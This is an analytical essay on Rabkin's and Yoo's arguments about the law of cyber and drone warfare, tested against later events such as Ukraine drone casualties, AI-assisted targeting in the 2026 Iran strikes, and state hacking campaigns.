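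Kadel first asked about the Tallinn Manual. Rabkin had mocked it in 2013, saying that the Red Cross's law of war was how Switzerland would have fought the Second World War. On the call he was more measured and made three objections. The first was that the drafters relied on Additional Protocol I, parts of which the United States disputes. That is a reason to check each rule, but it does not discredit the whole manual. Rabkin and Ariel Rabkin had themselves acknowledged that the United States accepts many of the protocol's provisions as customary law.

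Vitkowsky next objected to the ban on reprisals in kind. Some American allies shared this concern. Britain, France, Germany, Canada and Australia joined the protocol with reservations that claimed a right to such reprisals. The manual, however, is less of an obstacle than he implied. He wrote that its drafters had declared the ban on reprisals against civilian objects binding on all states, but the manual's rule applies the ban only to the protocol's parties, so the United States could still argue that it may retaliate in kind.

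Rabkin's last objection was that the drafters made no provision for humanitarian intervention, the use of force to protect people in another country from atrocities. He thought it "really shameful" that the United States had not tried to shut down Radio Rwanda to stop the calls for mass killing during the 1994 genocide. American officials considered jamming the broadcasts but decided against it, partly on legal grounds. If a similar case arose, Rabkin wanted the United States to disrupt the killers' communications and to announce in advance that international law allowed this.

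Rwanda is Rabkin's most persuasive example of a cyber operation against something other than a military target. The operation would do little harm and would aim to save lives, and the radio station would be helping to organise the killing. The example also fits the UN Charter fairly well, because Article 41 lists interrupting radio communications among the measures "not involving the use of armed force". But Article 41 gives that power to the Security Council, and Rabkin was thinking of cases where the United States would act alone.

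Jensen said that he and the other experts had tried to describe the law as it stood on the day of publication, and had probably got some of it wrong. He said the manuals are useful mainly because they prompt governments to agree or disagree, since scholars do not make international law. He accepted that Rabkin had identified unclear points, and said the experts had seldom been unanimous. He did not defend the choice of baseline or discuss Rwanda.

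Jensen also described a legal remedy, the countermeasure, that would give Rabkin part of what he wanted. A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act that one state commits against another to make it obey the law again. It resembles a reprisal, but states use it in peacetime and without armed force. If a foreign government disabled the computers at a country's ports, the victim might block that government's customs system until the attack stopped. Jensen said the United States had always supported countermeasures.

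Jensen thought governments most needed to clarify their views on sovereignty and on their duty to control hackers at home. Sovereignty matters in the Rwanda case because silencing a station through its computers might violate the country's sovereignty even if it did not amount to force. A later essay, the Hoover Institution's *"Defend Forward" and Sovereignty*, called the manual's commentary on this point "quite ambitious" because it makes illegal some operations that no more specific rule forbids.

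### Red lines, Russia and a caller

Kadel asked whether American policy on cyber retaliation had changed under President Trump. Rabkin saw no clear shift, though there were reports of an order giving the military's Cyber Command a more active role. He doubted that secrecy was sensible. He wanted the government to tell opponents which few acts would bring a "ferocious" response, rather than compile a long inventory of legal standards.

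His first example was bank data. People who study the subject had told him that states put up with surveillance, and even with false information and temporary shutdowns, which are a kind of vandalism. Changing the numbers in a bank's records is different, because no one can bank with confidence if hackers in Iran or Russia can alter a balance. Jensen said he "couldn't agree more" that such lines would help, and praised the British attorney general for recently setting out his government's views.

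Rabkin's other red line was interference with vote counting. Kadel asked whether Russian interference in the 2016 election was a problem for cyber policy, and Rabkin said that feeding information into American networks was not cyberwar. He said he would call it a misdemeanour, if it was illegal at all, and that the United States also promotes viewpoints abroad. Yoo agreed with him on deterrence but not on what the United States should deter. He had told Weingarten that Russia's attempt to influence the election was among the acts that called for retaliation.

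Rabkin said damage to voting machines would be far more serious. When Kadel asked whether he meant changing votes or making the machines fail, he answered that either would be "great cause for concern". Even a few altered votes would undermine trust in the announced totals. Jensen added that international law would prohibit changing votes as a form of intervention, because choosing a government is central to what a state does. He mentioned reports that Russians had got into voting machines in about thirty states, while Rabkin had seen no sign of damage to any. A federal indictment two months earlier had accused Russian officers of breaking into a state election board's website and stealing voters' details, but not of altering a count.

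The only caller said that officials in Dade County, Florida, had committed vote fraud by counting punch cards of a different colour from those the voters had used, and he called this an early case of cyber hacking. Rabkin interrupted to say that ballot stuffing is very old and that swapping cards takes someone on site. He was not worried that North Korean or Russian agents would infiltrate polling places. The caller conceded the point but said that hackers could easily get into electronic machines, and Rabkin agreed that these might be more vulnerable. When the caller brought up dead voters in Nassau County, Rabkin answered, "That's our problem, not their problem."

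Rabkin distinguished fraud that needs people on the spot, which is a matter for the local police, from fraud that a foreign government can commit from abroad, which it might be deterred from attempting. Some defences work against both. A caller pointed out that New York scanned paper ballots, so officials could check the machines' totals, but only through a recount. Rabkin hoped other states would pay attention.

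Kadel also asked about hackers who do not work for a government. Jensen said that countermeasures are lawful only against states, which leaves a gap. Rabkin would fill it by holding a country responsible for attacks from its territory, and would treat Russia's refusal to help find the hackers as an offence in itself. Jensen agreed with the principle but said that governments had hesitated to accept it. The United States might also hesitate if it followed the suggestion Rabkin and Ariel Rabkin made in 2012 of "turning a blind eye" to private activists who broke through other countries' internet censorship. It would then be failing in the duty that Rabkin later wanted to impose on Russia.

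Rabkin was also less confident about American defences than Yoo, who thought people exaggerated the country's vulnerability. He called the government "criminally negligent" for leaving its personnel files exposed to hackers. His own file was among them, and people later opened bank accounts in his name, though he said this might be a coincidence. Asked about the next few years, Jensen was "a bit optimistic" that governments would cooperate, but Rabkin expected no public commitments until something really bad happened.

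### Corrupting records and seizing assets

Rabkin's red line on bank data is in tension with Yoo's proposal to freeze North Korean leaders' foreign bank assets or transfer them out. If changing bank data threatens vital interests, it is hard to see why the United States should do it first.

Reprisal is one possible answer. Rabkin's view of retaliation would have allowed the United States to respond in kind if North Korea had corrupted American bank records. But Yoo proposed the seizure as a way to put pressure on North Korea over its nuclear weapons. He could have called North Korea's nuclear tests the original violation, since the Security Council had prohibited them, and under the broad definition that Rabkin used in 2012, a peacetime reprisal does not have to take the same form as the offence. Even so, a reprisal is aimed at the wrongdoer, and many of the banks Yoo would have had to break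 into were in countries that had not wronged the United States.

The difference between taking money and falsifying records is more promising. Rabkin had no general objection to taking property. In 2013 he praised the medieval practice of letting robbed merchants recover their losses from the robber's countrymen, and naval prize law also let a captor take an enemy's goods. In these cases the owner and amount of the seized property are known, and the captor can return it when the dispute ends. Secretly scrambling a bank's records, however, leaves every customer unsure of what they own.

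Whether the difference holds in practice depends on the method. Suppose a bank has 10,000 accounts. If its government orders it to freeze one, all 10,000 balances remain correct and the bank knows why the money cannot move. If an American hacker breaks in and transfers the money out, the transfer may change only two balances, but customers who hear of the break-in cannot tell which two. They then have the same reason to distrust the bank that Rabkin gave when explaining his red line. Yoo thought cyber methods would be the most effective, and he would have needed them to reach money held in uncooperative countries.

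Rabkin could still say that he was describing what the United States would punish, not proposing a rule for everyone. That removes the contradiction, but other governments would be less likely to respect a red line that the United States had already crossed. The two positions are also consistent if Yoo's seizures are limited to freezes that the banks' own governments order, but his proposal went well beyond that.

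## Rabkin's later views and the test of events, 2019 to 2026

Rabkin has said little in public about new weapons since the 2018 call. Searches found no later statement from him on autonomous weapons or on the AI that armed forces now use to find targets. He has kept speaking about the law of war, mostly in connection with Israel.

### Whether a just cause should change the rules

In November 2023, seven weeks after Hamas attacked Israel, Rabkin moderated the Federalist Society webinar *Navigating Self-Defense and International Law in Gaza*. His guests were Jennifer Maddocks, a former British army lawyer who teaches at West Point, and Paul Stephan, a law professor at the University of Virginia.

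Since neither Israel nor the United States has joined Additional Protocol I, Rabkin thought the dispute depended on customary law, and that countries that fight should have the most say in it. He said it was "just not interesting what Belgium's views are". Maddocks agreed that the practice of states that fight carries particular weight. But states that bomb have an interest in loose rules, and those that never fight can demand strict ones without having to fight under them.

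Rabkin also asked about civilians who stay after Israel warns them to leave, and suggested that "maybe they forfeit some of their civilian immunity". Maddocks disagreed, saying that Israel must still count them when it weighs the harm a strike will do. Rabkin's suggestion went beyond *Striking Power*, which proposed attacks on civilian property but not on civilians. He was putting questions to his guests, though, and may not have held the view himself. He was firmer about critics of Israel's strikes, saying that outsiders lack the facts needed to judge proportionality and that he wanted every commentator to admit it.

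In June 2025 Aylana Meisel interviewed Rabkin on Basic Law, a podcast of the Israel Law & Liberty Forum. According to the summary in JNS's *The rules of war are not what you think*, he argued that the moral legitimacy of a war must shape how the legal rules apply, especially in wars of survival such as Israel's against Hamas and Ukraine's against Russia.

This challenges the traditional separation between the law on starting a war and the law on fighting one. The argument for Rabkin's view is that applying the same rules to both sides helps an aggressor who hides among civilians, because the defender must either hold fire or be blamed for civilian deaths. But Russia also claims to be fighting for its survival. No court can settle such claims while the fighting lasts, so each side would grant itself the looser rules. A wounded prisoner also needs the same care whichever government started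 the war, and Marco Sassòli, in a 2007 essay that West Point's Lieber Institute has since excerpted, called the separation crucial to protecting the victims of war.

Rabkin may have meant something milder, closer to Stephan's 2023 observation that states with a broad view of self-defence already judge blockades and civilian losses more leniently. Either way, the 2025 argument uses a different test from the book's. In 2017 Rabkin and Yoo would have allowed an attack on a bank because it kills few people. If legitimacy is the test, an aggressor may not attack the bank even if nobody dies, and a country fighting for its survival may do much more.

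Yoo has kept the law on starting wars separate from the law on fighting them. *Another Reason for Regime Change* (Yoo, April 2026) defends the American and Israeli war on Iran and does not discuss AI. Yoo would loosen the law on starting wars so that a state could strike earlier at an enemy with missiles and nuclear weapons, but he applies the ordinary rules of fighting to both sides. He writes that Nazi Germany's wars of aggression did not release the United States from the Geneva Conventions.

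Those rules fit poorly with some of his own proposals. He condemned Iran for attacking the economies of neutral Gulf states and wrote that militaries may not threaten "the commerce of neutral nations". In 2017 he had proposed hacking Chinese companies because they traded with North Korea. He could answer that Iran's missiles and mines kill people, while his hackers would only have shut down computers, but his complaint about the closed Strait of Hormuz was largely economic. He also defended President Trump's threat to bomb Iran's power grid by arguing that soldiers and civilians share it. The book had wanted governments to stop relying on that conventional justification.

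### Cheap drones in Ukraine

By 2024 Yoo no longer expected the new weapons to transform war. In his essay for Cropsey, Moyar and Yoo's *Drones* (2024), a Hoover Institution collection, he pointed to the trenches and massed artillery in Ukraine and called the technology's benefits evolutionary. He still thought precision "may help" to spare civilians. His fellow contributor Mark Moyar, a military historian, compared the drone's effect on the battlefield to that of the machine gun, which had strengthened defence and produced a war of attrition. In 2017 Yoo had contrasted the machine gun's era with new weapons used by highly trained people.

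The typical drone in Ukraine is a small aircraft that a soldier with a few weeks of training steers through a video headset. Bing West, a former assistant secretary of defense, wrote in the collection by Cropsey and colleagues that Ukrainian garage workshops were building 62 kinds of drone for $300 to $500 apiece. In 2019 the defense publisher Janes forecast that the world would buy 82,000 drones over the next decade. Five years later Russia and Ukraine each aimed to make a million in a single year.

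The UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine published these civilian casualty figures in January 2026:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Killed, all weapons | 2,088 | 2,514 |
| Injured, all weapons | 9,138 | 12,142 |
| Killed by short-range drones | 226 | 577 |
| Injured by short-range drones | 1,528 | 3,288 |

Short-range drones caused about a quarter of the casualties in 2025 and three-fifths of the increase over 2024. Casualties from all other weapons rose too, by 14 per cent, so drones did not simply replace shells and missiles.

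A UN commission of inquiry concluded in May 2025 that Russian drone operators around Kherson had deliberately attacked civilians, and it called the killings crimes against humanity. The operators could see their victims on camera. A soldier can use a weapon precise enough to avoid a cyclist to chase one instead, so whether precision protects civilians depends on the operator and his orders.

Rabkin and Yoo have a reasonable defence. These drones are remotely piloted, not autonomous, and they carry a much smaller charge than a heavy artillery shell. Short-range drones killed 15 per cent of the civilians they hit in 2025, while other weapons killed 18 per cent. UN monitors recorded far more civilian deaths in 2022, when Russia relied on shells, rockets and bombs. If Russia had only those weapons today, it might be flattening Kherson instead of hunting people in its streets.

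However, the front ran through large cities in 2022 and has moved slowly since, and this, rather than drones, could explain much of the fall. West noted that drones were also making up for Ukraine's shortage of shells. Without drones, some attacks would have been made with heavier weapons and others would never have happened. The UN counts cannot separate these two kinds of attack, so they cannot show how many civilians would have died without drones.

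The claim about highly trained users has held up worse. Three months into the Iran war, former CIA official Amy McAuliffe described how the technology had spread, at the Council on Foreign Relations panel *AI, Drones, and the Iran War*. Iran began giving Russia parts and blueprints for its Shahed attack drones in about 2022. Russia improved the drones, and credible reports suggested it was now sending better ones back to Iran. Shaheds that crashed in Ukraine contained ordinary commercial parts from Europe, China and the United States.

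Iran then used thousands of cheap drones against Israel and the Gulf states. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general on the panel, said that as far as anyone could tell, the drones had no AI. Most flew to preprogrammed coordinates. Iran hit hotels, an Amazon data centre and Qatari gas plants, which McAuliffe thought would need years to recover. Rabkin and Yoo had recommended coercion through civilian infrastructure. Iran used this method, but with explosives, and it was a government they wanted to restrain.

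### The strikes on Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces planned strikes with the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines some 170 sources of intelligence and helps officers find and rank targets. Officers decide whether to strike, so Maven is not an autonomous weapon. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told the Council on Foreign Relations that Maven had assisted more than 13,000 strikes in about 38 days, or roughly 340 a day.

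On the first day of the war, a Tomahawk missile hit a girls' school in Minab. Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) that the strike killed about 120 children. Eight weeks into the war, Wu (2026) reported on the legal news site Jurist that at least 1,443 Iranian civilians had been killed, including 217 children. If the two counts are comparable, the strike killed more than half of those children.

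Yoo wrote in April that either mistaken intelligence or a malfunction might explain why the missile hit the school. The difference matters for his 2017 claim that better targeting reduces harm to civilians. A malfunction would mean the weapon was less precise than its supporters say, but if the intelligence was mistaken, the missile hit the school because it flew exactly where its operators sent it.

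Most of the reported evidence points to bad intelligence. Shanahan, who ran Project Maven in its early days, thought that the site was already in a target database as a Revolutionary Guard facility and that people failed to notice a school now occupied part of it. He said he had few facts and was going by 36 years of military experience. Feldstein suggested the information may have been ten or twelve years old. According to Newsweek, press reports citing American officials blamed outdated intelligence, failure to heed warnings and too much reliance on AI.

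Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, September 2026). That could be true even if officers relied on Maven too much, since a program that passes on an old database entry may be working as intended. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, so nobody outside it can yet say how much each failure contributed. Earlier that month, Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026) set out in *Questions for Congress* what legislators should ask defence officials about AI targeting and the protection of civilians.

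The pace may have made such mistakes harder to catch. Feldstein estimated that a thousand strikes a day left about seventy seconds for each decision. The estimate assumes that officers took the targets one after another, but many teams work at once and vet fixed targets beforehand. Still, Shanahan worried that commanders under pressure to find more targets would start to approve them without proper review. He also questioned the need for a thousand targets a day if hitting the right ten might have been enough.

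Supporters of the technology can argue that Minab is a reason for more automation. Shanahan thought AI could have compared the database with public maps, which clearly showed a school, and warned the planners. This is plausible, and the check would be easy to add. But the American targeting system already used AI at almost every stage, and either nobody had built that check or it did not work.

Yoo's broader defence was that the two countries had struck more than nine thousand targets, overwhelmingly military ones, with "the highest regard for minimizing civilian casualties possible". By Rabkin's standard, Yoo did not have the facts to say so. Feldstein knew of no public error rate for the Iran strikes. He cited reports of a rate of about 10 per cent for similar Israeli systems in Gaza, but there is no good reason to assume that Maven's rate is the same.

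A rough comparison with Kosovo does not obviously favour the newer methods. In 1999 NATO flew about 10,500 strike sorties and Human Rights Watch counted about 500 civilian deaths, or one for every 21 sorties. Wu's figure for Iran works out at one death for every nine of the 13,000 strikes. But the Iranian total includes people killed by Israel, the 13,000 may not include Israeli strikes, and a sortie is not the same as a strike. The comparison doesn't support the claim that targeting has become much better, though it doesn't show that targeting has become worse either.

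Rabkin and Yoo need an estimate of how many people would have died if the United States had attacked the same targets with older weapons, and no one has one. Carpet-bombing the same bases would surely have killed more people, but planners without Maven might have chosen far fewer targets. If AI halves the deaths per strike but lets an air force strike three times as often, total deaths rise by half.

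### Retaliation against hackers

Yoo wrote in 2024 that the threat of retaliation had restrained enemies where legal argument had not, and his historical example was nuclear deterrence. American policy since 2018 provides a partial test of his and Rabkin's claim that readiness to retaliate would deter cyberattacks.

Yoo's complaint that America lacked the will to use its hackers was out of date within a year. In August 2018 President Trump made it easier for Cyber Command to attack foreign networks. A month later the Pentagon adopted a strategy of "defending forward", or disrupting hackers on their own systems before they reach American ones. According to American officials, Cyber Command cut the internet connection of a Russian propaganda company on the day of the 2018 midterm elections. In 2019 it attacked Iranian military computers after Iran shot down an American drone.

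State hacking continued. In 2020 Russian intelligence broke into several federal departments' networks through a SolarWinds software update. In August 2025 agencies from the United States and a dozen allies described a Chinese campaign, known as Salt Typhoon, that had broken into telephone networks around the world. Both were spying operations, which Rabkin had said states tolerate. The actions of another Chinese group, Volt Typhoon, are harder to excuse, because American agencies reported in 2024 that it had hidden inside energy, water and transport networks, apparently to prepare for sabotage in a future war.

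Ordinary crime is a poor test of deterrence between states. The FBI reported in April 2025 that Americans lost $16.6 billion to internet crime in 2024, a third more than in 2023. Much of this was investment fraud, and gangs that defraud pensioners have little reason to fear Cyber Command. Rabkin's proposal to hold governments responsible for hackers on their territory might affect some of these gangs, but the United States has not applied it consistently enough to tell. North Korea's hackers steal for the state, so their thefts are both crime and state action. In February 2025 the FBI blamed North Korea for stealing about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit.

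The record looks better for Rabkin's short list of acts to deter than for Yoo's longer one. In 2018 Rabkin wanted to deter foreign governments from corrupting a major American bank's records or changing an American vote count, and none is known to have done either. Yoo had also wanted to deter Russian influence campaigns, but American intelligence agencies reported more of them in the elections of 2020 and 2024.

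Fear of retaliation may explain little even of Rabkin's list. Washington never announced the few clear red lines he asked for. China holds too many dollar assets to gain from a panic in American banks, and most American voters use paper ballots, which officials can recount. "Defending forward" also differs somewhat from the policy he and Yoo proposed. It tries to stop hackers by interfering with their work, partly because its designers doubted that threats alone would deter attacks short of war. Much of what Cyber Command does is secret, and outsiders cannot count the attacks that governments decided against.
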